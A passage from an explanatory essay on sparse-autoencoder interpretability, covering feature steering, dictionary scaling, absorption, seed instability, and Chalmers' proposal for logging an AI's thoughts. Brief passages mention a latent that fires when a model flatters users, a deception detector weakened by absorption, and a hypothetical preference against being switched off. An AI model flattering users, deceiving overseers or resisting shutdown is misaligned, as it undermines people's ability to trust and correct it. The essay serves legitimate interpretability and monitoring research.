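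These tests show when a latent is active, but not what it does. To test its effect, researchers set its strength to a chosen value while the model runs. Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate latent at ten times its highest normal value. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024).

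Another latent was active at errors in computer code. It responded to a misspelt variable in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When Templeton and colleagues amplified it, the model produced an error message for a program with no errors. When they set it to a large negative value, the model gave a program containing an error the output that a correct version would have produced.

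SAE training uses only the activations, not their later effects, so effects that match a latent's label are good evidence for the label. But setting a latent to ten times its maximum puts the model in a state that ordinary text would never produce. The experiment shows that the direction can control the output, but it is weaker evidence about the direction's usual role.

Removing a latent that is active at its normal strength tests that role better. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", removed each active latent in turn, and measured how much each removal changed the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". The two latents with the largest effects had labels about wanting to be alone and about sadness.

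A dictionary might also describe patterns in the text that the model never uses, as Hänni and colleagues' result about random layers suggests. To check for this, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a copy of their model with shuffled weights. Many of this SAE's latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The trained model's dictionary was much richer, so its latents can't all come from the text alone.

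### From 4,096 latents to 34 million

Bricken and colleagues worked with a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents and studied one with 4,096 most closely. It was unclear whether the method would work for a large model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published three dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 33,554,432 latents. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on a late layer of GPT-4 the same year.

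| Language model | Latents | Dead latents | Quality of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model | 4,096 | 4% | 79% of the MLP's benefit recovered |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% | at least 65% of variance explained |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 35% | at least 65% of variance explained |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | at least 65% of variance explained |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | predictions as good as with 10% of GPT-4's training compute |

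A dead latent is one that is never active in a large sample of text. In the one-layer model, a further 7% of latents were active on fewer than one token in a million. The 34-million dictionary had only about 12 million live latents, so it had about 11 times as many live latents as the smallest dictionary for the same model, despite being 32 times as large.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without precautions. They reduced the share to 7% by initializing the encoder with the decoder's directions and training dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Some latents may only seem dead because the sample is too small. The samples for Claude 3 Sonnet had 10 million tokens. If a concept occurs once in 100 million tokens, a working latent for it has a 90% chance of never being active in such a sample.

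The three measures of reconstruction are not comparable. For the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The drop in performance was 21% of the drop from setting the activations to zero. A dictionary with 131,072 latents reduced this figure to 5.5%.

Gao and colleagues warn that comparing an SAE's reconstruction with zeroing the residual stream is misleading for a large model, because zeroing does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good. By that measure, their SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. Yet with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

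The third measure, explained variance, is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It does not measure what the model does with those activations. A figure of 65% means that up to 35% of the variation is missing. The missing part could be noise, or it could include features the model needs.

The share of latents that people can interpret is even harder to determine. In Bricken and colleagues' study, one of the researchers scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't even guess what a neuron stood for. The researchers considered anything that scored above 8 quite interpretable, but called this judgement very subjective. Any percentage of interpretable latents would depend on that cutoff.

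Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, using labels and predictions by Claude 3 Opus, and found the latents significantly easier to interpret on average. Most of the latents also did not simply copy a single earlier neuron. For 82% of those they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent's activity. Gao and colleagues were more cautious about GPT-4. They found many latents with easily recognisable patterns, but said that a large fraction of randomly chosen activations did not yet fit a single meaning well enough.

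These results show that SAEs are a clear improvement on reading neurons one at a time. But not every entry in a dictionary is a feature with a reliable meaning, so the dictionary's size is not a count of the concepts in the model.

### The missing London boroughs

Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs and many streets in them. Templeton and colleagues looked for a latent for each borough. They gave the model the borough's name, took the five most active latents and had Claude 3 Sonnet write a label for each. A person then judged whether any of the labels referred to that borough or some part of it. Even the dictionary with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs.

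The result depends somewhat on how strictly the person judges the labels. The label "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not have counted as a match for Feynman, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely have counted.

To find out why some concepts were missing, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. The dictionaries almost always had a latent for common concepts but usually lacked one for rare concepts. Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts, and the frequency cut-off was similar in all four categories.

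The cut-off also followed a simple rule. If a dictionary has *N* live latents, a concept has about an even chance of having its own latent when it occurs roughly once in *N* tokens. (The actual cut-offs were slightly lower.) We can use the shares of dead latents to work out *N* for each dictionary:

1,048,576 × 0.98 ≈ 1.0 million

4,194,304 × 0.65 ≈ 2.7 million

33,554,432 × 0.35 ≈ 11.7 million

The largest dictionary should include about half of the concepts that occur once in 12 million tokens. A dictionary would need about a billion live latents to do the same for concepts that occur once in a billion tokens.

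Templeton and colleagues suggest a possible explanation. In many collections, including the words of a language, the *n*th most common item appears about 1/*n* as often as the most common one. If concepts follow this pattern and a dictionary learns the *N* most common ones, its frequency cut-off will be proportional to 1/*N*. A dictionary would then have no natural finished size, because making it ten times as large would always add concepts up to ten times rarer.

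It isn't clear whether the rule describes Claude or only the SAE. The two had similar training data, so a concept that the SAE rarely encountered was probably also rare for Claude. A missing latent also doesn't mean that the information is missing. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that a model could represent New York City with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. Claude might represent some London boroughs in a similar way, in which case the dictionary doesn't need separate entries for them.

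Templeton and colleagues believe they are probably missing most of Claude 3 Sonnet's features, perhaps by orders of magnitude. They have no estimate of the total and no way to recognise a complete set, and they are not sure that a complete set is the right goal. Finding all the features in all layers with their method, which Anthropic's summary calls "cost-prohibitive", would take much more computing power than training Claude did.

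Some rough arithmetic shows why. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, an SAE with a million latents needs a million rows of encoder weights and a million decoder directions:

2 × 4,096 × 1,048,576 ≈ 8.6 billion weights

That is slightly more weights than Llama-3.1-8B has, and the SAE covers only one layer. With a billion latents, it would have 8.2 trillion.

The computing power for training depends on the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion multiplies the number of latents by about 83. If an SAE has to encounter each feature a certain number of times, Templeton and colleagues expect the data to grow in proportion to the number of latents, so training would take 83 × 83 ≈ 6,900 times as much computing power. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4, the necessary data grew more slowly, as the number of latents to the power 0.65, which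 would reduce the increase to about 1,500 times. They point out that such slow growth can't continue forever, because each latent would eventually have almost no data to learn from.

### Dictionaries for every layer

Later work has focused less on building ever larger dictionaries for a single layer. In December 2025, Google released dictionaries for its open Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for three places in every layer of all five models, each with between about 16,000 and a million latents. According to the accompanying announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), producing them involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters in total.

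The largest model in the family has 62 layers. If we take one SAE with 262,144 latents for each of the three places in each layer, there are

62 × 3 × 262,144 ≈ 49 million latents

But this figure would be a poor estimate of the number of features. When McDougall and colleagues combined dictionaries from different layers, they found that many latents represented roughly the same concept. A feature that stays in the residual stream from layer 10 to layer 40 can have a separate entry for each of those layers.

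Crosscoders use one dictionary for several layers, so a feature that persists across layers can have a single entry. *Gemma Scope 2* includes crosscoders that cover four layers of each model. Each latent in these crosscoders reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and later ones.

An SAE describes what a vector contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder helps with this by reading the vector that enters an MLP and reconstructing what the MLP adds to it. For example, one of its latents might become active when "Italy" and "food" are both present and then write "Italian food". A list of a transcoder's latents is therefore partly a list of steps in a computation. Cross-layer transcoders do this for many layers at once, but without special techniques, the computation they require grows with the square of the number of layers. Google trained them only for the two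 smallest models.

Google also adapted its dictionaries to the chat versions of its models by training the dictionaries further on real users' questions and the models' answers. Templeton and colleagues had used no text in chat format, although their latents also responded to conversations and even to pictures. Another change, Matryoshka training, requires the first part of each dictionary to give a reasonable reconstruction without the rest. This makes the dictionary more likely to have separate entries for general concepts. It also reduces absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one in some cases that the general one should cover.

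A smaller dictionary is sometimes more useful than a larger one. For researchers looking for features connected with a certain behaviour, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with about 262,000 latents for most purposes, although the collection includes some with a million.

Anyone can look up individual latents. Bricken and colleagues published browsable pages for 90 dictionaries, and Gao and colleagues released a viewer for their GPT-4 dictionary. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models, hosts an interactive demo of *Gemma Scope 2*. One of Google DeepMind's example latents is labelled "Online scams and fraudulent emails" and responds to phrases such as "Nigerian Prince". Such an entry combines a direction with examples and a label, much like the catalogue entries for the closed world. But a program found the direction and a language model may have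 written the label, so a reader has to check how well the label fits the direction.

Researchers have also begun to use dictionaries to trace the steps a model takes between a question and its answer. In a 2025 study, Anthropic did this with its Claude models and found features shared by English, French and Chinese. Where a model uses one feature for a concept in all three languages, a catalogue needs one entry instead of three. Growth in model size may partly offset this saving, because Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet are now several generations old.

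## Whether a feature dictionary can be complete or unique

Many interpretability researchers hoped that SAEs would lead to something like the periodic table, which has a place for every chemical element, contains no element that is a mixture of others, and is used by chemists everywhere. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it has three similar properties. It must include every feature the network uses (completeness), none of its features can break down into smaller ones (atomicity), and it must be the only correct set (uniqueness).

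Even a dictionary with 34 million latents was incomplete, because it was missing some London boroughs. But larger dictionaries included more of the boroughs than smaller ones, so perhaps a large enough one would include everything.

### The error that remains

Nobody has a full list of a language model's features to check a dictionary against. Researchers can, however, examine what its reconstructions leave out. If a dictionary only lacked rare features, adding latents should bring the error steadily closer to zero. Gao and colleagues found that it doesn't. For their dictionaries of GPT-4's activations, the formula that fitted best was

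error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

where *n* is the number of latents and *k* is the number active at once. An error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average vector. The second term doesn't contain *n*, so adding latents can't reduce it. With 32 active latents, the formula gives these errors:

| Latents | First term | Second term | Total error |
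|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| 1 trillion | 2% | 20% | 22% |

Allowing 128 active latents lowers the second term only to about 18%. The two lower rows assume dictionaries far larger than any that Gao and colleagues trained, and the formula can't hold for dictionaries large enough to give every vector its own entry. The formula describes what the usual kind of training seems to approach as dictionaries grow.

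The constant term doesn't prove that features are missing. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the activations may be noise, which wouldn't belong in a list of features, or may have a structure other than a sum of a few directions.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for patterns in the reconstruction error. Suppose an SAE has a latent for Italy, with the direction (1, 0), but none for food, with the direction (0, 1). It reconstructs (2, 3) as (2, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 3). A linear rule that replaces the first number with zero and keeps the second predicts this error from the original vector. So if an error comes from missing directions, a linear rule should predict much of it.

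Engels and colleagues fitted a linear rule to predict SAEs' reconstruction errors from the activations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted it on 150,000 activation vectors and tested it on 97,000 others. Depending on the SAE, the rule explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the errors. They call the rest nonlinear error. When dictionaries grew but the number of active latents was fixed, the nonlinear error stayed about the same in the middle layers of Gemma 2 and shrank somewhat in other layers. Larger and smaller dictionaries did badly on largely the same tokens.

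If these trends continue, the error has three parts: error from absent features, which a larger dictionary would add; linear error that remains even in very large dictionaries; and nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear errors to look for more features. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. This is modest evidence that the nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features.

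Adding either type of error back to the SAE's reconstruction improved the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to the amount added, so the error isn't just harmless noise. A better method for choosing the active latents reduced the total error a little but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. A dictionary of this type therefore seems to miss something the model uses, and increasing its size may not fix this.

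### Stitching dictionaries together

Researchers can also test for missing features by comparing a small dictionary with a larger one. Leask and colleagues studied eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller dictionary was missing something. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary probably covered that information already, and the stitched version counts it twice.

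In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask give the results for the two smallest dictionaries. They added each of the larger dictionary's 1,536 latents to the smaller one separately. They counted a latent as having a close match if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with some direction in the smaller dictionary.

| Latents in the larger dictionary | Reconstruction improved | Reconstruction got worse |
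|---|---|---|
| 657 without a close match | 628 | 29 |
| 879 with a close match | 281 | 598 |

One of the 657 latents was active on "make sure". The nearest latents in the smaller dictionary were for words such as "suggest" and "surely", which have little to do with that phrase. Adding all 657 reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. Bussmann and Leask admit that the cut-off of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary, and with 281 exceptions it doesn't separate the two kinds cleanly. But nearly every latent without a match added information.

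Leask and colleagues found new latents each time they enlarged the dictionary, from 768 latents up to 12,288, so each of the smaller dictionaries was incomplete. The experiment can't show that every possible dictionary would be incomplete, and it didn't include any as large as those for Claude or GPT-4.

### Blue squares and Einstein

More than half of the latents in the dictionary of 1,536 had a close match in the smaller one, so a larger dictionary's extra entries don't all represent new information. Some are more specific versions of an existing entry, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a general latent for mathematics may split into latents for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a dictionary for Gemma 2 had separate latents for words beginning with a capital "L" and words beginning with a small "l".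 They point out that this need not cause problems, since both latents are easy to identify and some tasks may require the distinction.

Splitting an entry could bring a dictionary closer to being atomic if that entry was a mixture of smaller ones. But Leask and colleagues found that some latents in larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, and seemed to combine features that the smaller dictionary had kept apart.

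Their example is a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for every coloured shape, and use only one at a time. SAE training favours the second dictionary. Suppose "blue" and "square" have directions of length 1 at right angles, and both features have strength 1. Their sum then has length √2. With the penalty of 0.1 on total strength that we used earlier, the two exact descriptions cost

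blue and square: 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2

blue square: 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.14

For 100 colours and 100 shapes, a dictionary needs 200 latents if each colour and each shape has its own, but 10,000 if each combination does. The larger dictionary hides the parts that the network combines, and we would learn nothing from it about the network's features that we couldn't learn from the smaller one.

Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the directions in another SAE's dictionary to find out whether real latents are combinations. This meta-SAE represented each of the 49,152 latents as a sum of about four of its 2,304 entries. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital "E". The latent for the Android operating system broke down into entries for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

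The researchers also tested whether these parts were informative by giving GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the labels of a latent's parts and asking which of five latents they belonged to. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-SAE's entries also resembled the latents in an ordinary dictionary of about the same size, as we would expect if larger dictionaries combine entries from smaller ones.

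This is good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but it doesn't show that parts such as "scientist" and "Germany" are atomic. The meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein latent may include something specific to Einstein that its parts leave out. The decomposition also doesn't show how the model computes. A model could have a single feature for Einstein whose direction lies close to those for scientists and Germany, perhaps because the model uses all three in similar contexts.

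### The word that did not start with S

A latent can also have exceptions that aren't apparent from its label. Chanin and colleagues studied a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. One latent in a dictionary for Gemma 2 seemed to represent "starts with S" and was active on most words that do. But it did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word.

Another latent, for the word "short", was active instead. Its direction included about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount. When the researchers switched off the latent for "short", the model became much less likely to name the letter S. If they first removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, switching it off had little effect. Chanin and colleagues use the term "absorption"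 for cases like this, where a specific latent replaces a general one.

The researchers reproduced this with synthetic data that had only four features. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then changed the second feature so that it occurred only with the first, just as "short" always comes with "starts with S". The SAE's first latent then did not activate when the second feature was present, and its second latent pointed in the direction of the two features added together.

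As with the blue square, the reason is sparsity. Representing "short" with a single latent keeps fewer latents active than using one for the word and another for its first letter. This tends to happen whenever one feature implies another. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the examples of "pig", which implies "mammal", and "red", which implies "colour". A dictionary might therefore contain "pig" and "mammal except pig".

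Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. They probably underestimated how often it occurs, because they counted only cases in which the main latents were completely inactive and one other latent clearly took over.

Absorption makes it risky to use a dictionary's latent as a detector. If a latent seems to represent deception, its strongest examples won't show whether a more specific latent activates in its place for a few kinds of deception. We could label the general latent well and still miss those cases.

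The nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries of *Gemma Scope 2* reduce absorption because their first part has to work without the rest. If that part has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", training penalises the "starts with S" latent for not activating on "short". This helps if the general latent is in an earlier part than the specific one. Researchers still have to choose the number and size of the parts, so different choices may give different dictionaries.

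### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether repeating the training gives the same dictionary when every such choice is fixed, including the dictionary's size and the training data. SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order but different seeds.

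The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 5 in one may correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair latents across the two dictionaries to maximize their average similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

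Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a small model and found that the two shared only 42% of their latents. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the small model, and about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The algorithm had paired it with a latent in the other dictionary for short groups of characters inside longer words. On average, though, latents shared by more of the dictionaries had labels that fitted them better.

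The overlap depends on how researchers train the SAEs. Training for longer increased it, while adding latents or allowing more of them to be active reduced it. SAEs with the older penalty on total strength agreed more than those with TopK, and earlier studies of small dictionaries trained with that penalty found that over 90% of latents were shared. Google told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in the first *Gemma Scope* collection, so similarities between those dictionaries may partly reflect their common starting point.

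Dictionaries trained from different seeds can disagree and still describe the same thing. On an unmarked flat surface, for example, one person may describe positions using the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another uses (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). None of the directions match, but both pairs cover the same surface. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence of something similar in SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.

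Gerasimov and colleagues estimated, for each latent, the probability that a similar one would appear in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents contributed most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and many responded to rare details of how a text was written. But together they reflected small groups of dimensions that reappeared across seeds. In an artificial example with known features, the researchers showed that an SAE could recover such a group correctly even though the individual latents within it varied.

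This makes the disagreement between seeds matter less to someone who wants to know what a model mainly relies on, but it doesn't restore a unique list of directions. One response is to use the groups as the dictionary's entries, so that each entry is a small subspace. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes this approach and compares it with ordinary SAEs on the first-letter test for absorption.

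Agreement between seeds wouldn't be enough either, because two dictionaries could agree on patterns that come from the text rather than from anything the model learned. Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference between the dictionaries for their trained model and its shuffled copy, but *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual automatic scores can miss such differences. These scores mainly test whether a label predicts when a latent is active, so a latent that responds to every "Tuesday" can score well even if the network has learned nothing about days.

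### Guessing the total

If a dictionary isn't complete, we might still be able to estimate how many features there are. Some of the earliest work on SAEs tried to do this. Researchers made artificial vectors of 256 numbers from 512 known features, with about five active at a time, and found that an SAE could recover nearly all of them. They then looked for signs of the right dictionary size that wouldn't require knowing the answer:

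- Dead latents almost never appeared until the dictionary had more than 512 entries.
- The error changed in a recognisable way once the dictionary was large enough.
- Dictionaries of different sizes agreed best when the smaller one had about the right number of entries.

The signs disagreed when the researchers applied the same method to a real language model with 31 million parameters, whose vectors also had 256 numbers. Even a dictionary with 102,400 entries had no dead latents, which suggested more than 100,000 features, but the error suggested a total nearer 32,000. The average similarity between dictionaries of different sizes was at most about 0.4, too low to give a reliable answer. The researchers had little confidence in the figure of 100,000.

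Later results show that dead latents are a poor guide to whether a dictionary is complete. Most of the latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary were dead, yet it lacked features for many London boroughs. Gao and colleagues also found that the number of dead latents depends heavily on the training method.

The overlap between seeds suggests another method. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If Paulo and Belrose's SAEs each picked 32,768 features at random from a larger total, an overlap of 42% would mean that the total is

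32,768 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 78,000

We can check this against the results for nine SAEs. If each latent had a 42% chance of appearing in any other dictionary, the share missing from all eight others would be

0.58^8 ≈ 1.3%

About 35% of latents actually appeared in none of the eight other dictionaries. For that to happen, a latent's chance of appearing in each one would have to be only about 12%, since 0.88^8 is about 0.35, and the total would then be around 270,000. The two estimates differ so much because some latents appear in almost every dictionary and others hardly ever do, whereas the method assumes that all are equally easy to find. It also assumes that every latent is a feature. If many of the unmatched latents are only different ways of dividing up the same subspace, even 270,000 could be too high.

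### Latents that pile up on a curve

Counting latents would be misleading even if every latent described something real, because a dictionary can use many latents for a single feature. For example, Bussmann and Leask report that a GPT-2 dictionary of 768 latents had one for weekdays in general, while a dictionary of 49,152 had some for individual days and others for several days together. If a feature is a continuous curve (a manifold), there may be no natural point to stop adding latents.

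Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle. SAEs with more latents covered the circle in shorter arcs, and the sum of error and penalty kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents.

A dictionary has a limited number of latents, so each one it spends on a common circle is unavailable for something rarer. Suppose that a circular feature is active at one token in 10 and another feature at one token in a million. Suppose also that the error on the circle falls as *n*^−0.1, where *n* is the number of latents assigned to it. This is slow, since 1,000 latents would still leave half the error. If missing the rare feature costs an error of 1, its first latent reduces the average error by one millionth. An additional latent on the circle reduces it by about

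1/10 × 0.1 × *n*^−1.1 = 0.01 × *n*^−1.1

This equals one millionth when *n* is about 4,300, so the SAE would do better to put roughly 4,300 latents on the circle before using one for the rare feature.

Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary with 100 million latents, in which the most common feature was a curve and all the others were ordinary. When the error on the curve fell slowly enough, nearly all the latents went to the curve, and the dictionary represented only 3 million features. The outcome depends on how quickly frequency falls from the most common feature to the rarest, and how quickly extra latents reduce the error on a curve. If the error falls faster than the frequency, the number of features represented grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If it falls more slowly, the share of latents that represent new features keeps shrinking as the dictionary grows.

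Nobody knows either rate for a real language model, and Michaud and colleagues leave open whether SAEs waste latents in this way. Their experiments give some reason to doubt it. The SAEs stopped gaining from extra latents early on when the points lay at varying distances from the centre instead of exactly on a circle. Real features may also vary in their distance from the centre. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, uncertainty about the weekday moved vectors closer to the centre of the circle.

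We can look for wasted latents by checking how similar neighbouring directions in a dictionary are, since latents that crowd onto one curve should point almost the same way. But a cluster of similar directions could also represent several related features. Without knowing which features exist, we can't infer the number of features from the number of latents.

### Useful without being canonical

Many researchers have given up the idea of a single correct list in response to these results. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activation space, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. Someone studying how a model handles chemistry may want a separate latent for each element, while someone looking for chemistry in general might do better with a smaller dictionary. Both dictionaries can be accurate although neither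 includes everything.

If dictionaries are judged by their usefulness, they have to be compared with simpler tools. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes trained directly on activations were better than probes on SAE latents at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team then made SAE research a lower priority. The result makes sense for a concept that researchers can name in advance and illustrate with examples. The latents are computed from the activation vector, so they can't contain more information about the request than it does, and they may leave out information useful to the probe.

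A probe can't find a concept that nobody has thought to look for, as Kenny Peng and colleagues pointed out later in 2025 in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. An incomplete dictionary can still suggest an unexpected concept, which researchers can then test with a probe or by changing the activations. Google DeepMind itself released *Gemma Scope 2* at the end of that year.

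Other researchers have looked for units in the weights instead of the activations. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. A successful split would give a list of the operations a network can perform, such as moving two places around the circle of weekdays, without a separate entry for each point on the circle. They first tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. The question of atomic units also arises for weights, because a component that handles all seven days might divide into several that handle one day each, and researchers have to decide how much gain in simplicity justifies adding a component.

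## Recording the thoughts that are active instead of listing all possible ones

The largest SAE dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 33,554,432 latents, but only around 100 are active at a time, according to Chalmers. Identifying one latent takes 25 bits, since 2^25 = 33,554,432, so a list of 100 takes 2,500 bits. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a record of the active latents would have about 100,000 entries, which is easy to store. We can keep such a record even if the dictionary is incomplete or only one of several possible ones.

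Chalmers wants to record thoughts as well as features. He proposes thought logging, in which a second system examines an AI system while it runs and lists its propositional attitudes over time. For a program playing chess, part of the log might look like this:

| Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Win the game |
| Judgement, 80% confident | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | Move the queen to f8 |
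| Action | Move the queen to f8 |

David Lewis described a similar format in 1974. He imagined using every physical fact about a man called Karl to work out what Karl believes and desires. Each of Lewis's entries gives an attitude, its strength, the time and a sentence that expresses the proposition. Chalmers would allow other attitudes too, and new notation for propositions that no existing sentence expresses. He also suggests two extensions. Reason logging would link an attitude to the ones that led to it. For example, it would link the goal of moving the queen to the goal of winning and the judgement about f8. Mechanism logging would show which parts of the network produced each attitude.

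Lewis didn't regard interpreting Karl as a real-life task, because nobody has complete knowledge of a person's brain. Researchers can record every activation in a neural network, so they have a head start. But they still lack a theory for inferring attitudes from those activations. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

### Three ways to keep the log finite

Chalmers accepts that a full log is impossible if a system has infinitely many attitudes, as the *p or q* case suggests. He mentions three ways to keep the log finite: record only active attitudes, record only the most significant ones, or search for those that meet a chosen criterion.

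A log of active attitudes would include the judgement about f8 but not the program's knowledge of how knights move, unless the program was using that knowledge. It would also leave out a goal that is inactive today but would affect the program's behaviour tomorrow. Dennett's chess program, which brings its queen out early without any rule to do so, might never produce an entry about this habit.

A log restricted to active attitudes can still be infinite. On the possible-worlds view of propositions, a model that is actively representing that there are eight planets also represents infinitely many other propositions. To stay finite, the log has to record "there are eight planets" once and let the reader infer the consequences.

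To record the most significant attitudes, we need a way to rank them, which depends on what the log is for. A chess coach would want the program's confidence in each move, while a safety researcher might care more about a faint preference for not being switched off. We could measure how much the output changes when we remove an attitude, but this would give a low score to anything that matters only in situations we haven't tested.

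A search can deal with an infinite set of attitudes because it doesn't need to list them all. For any number *N*, we could ask whether the model believes that there are fewer than *N* planets. But we find only what we think to ask about. Two networks can also give the same answers while working differently. One might store "*p* or *q*", while another stores only *p* and infers "*p* or *q*" when asked. Both believe "*p* or *q*" according to the search, but if we edit *p*, the second network's answer may change while the first network's stays the same. A mechanism log could record this difference.

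### What a log of features leaves out

We could connect an SAE to a model during ordinary use and record which latents are active at every token. Chalmers calls this feature logging and regards it as a possible step towards thought logging.

If the log shows only *kill* and *humans*, we can't tell a command from a prohibition. A feature for *not* would help only if we knew what it applied to. "Kill the weeds, not the humans" and "Kill the humans, not the weeds" would activate the same four features. Propositional probes can recover some of the missing structure, but only for the relations their designers chose.

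Even a log that recorded the whole proposition would leave out the model's attitude toward it. Chalmers points out that believing a war has occurred is very different from having a war as a goal. The model might also only be supposing that a war has occurred, to reason about what would follow. Some features may encode attitudes such as uncertainty, but then the log has to show what the model is uncertain about. If features for *uncertain*, *war* and *earthquake* are all active, the model may be unsure about either event.

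Some features may reflect how the model behaves rather than concepts it is using. For example, one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model flatters the user. But Chalmers notes that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, just as a person can be hot-tempered without thinking about tempers.

### Training a model to read activations

Instead of choosing labels in advance, researchers can have a language model describe an activation vector in ordinary sentences. An early approach inserted the vector into a prompt and let the model interpret it, although its training had not prepared it for such input. Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA in 2024 to train a model specifically for this task. As Barez and colleagues explain, the training has three steps:

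1. A commercial language model writes a "control prompt" that should give the target model some attribute, such as a goal or a persona. It also writes a question about that attribute and the correct answer.
2. The target model processes the control prompt, and the researchers save its activations.
3. The researchers train a second model, the reader, to produce the answer from the activations and the question.

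For example, the control prompt might tell the target model to talk like a pirate. The reader would receive the activations and the question "How will the assistant speak?", and training would reward the answer "like a pirate". Barez and colleagues list generalisation as a problem, because a reader may learn to recognise only the kinds of attributes in its training data.

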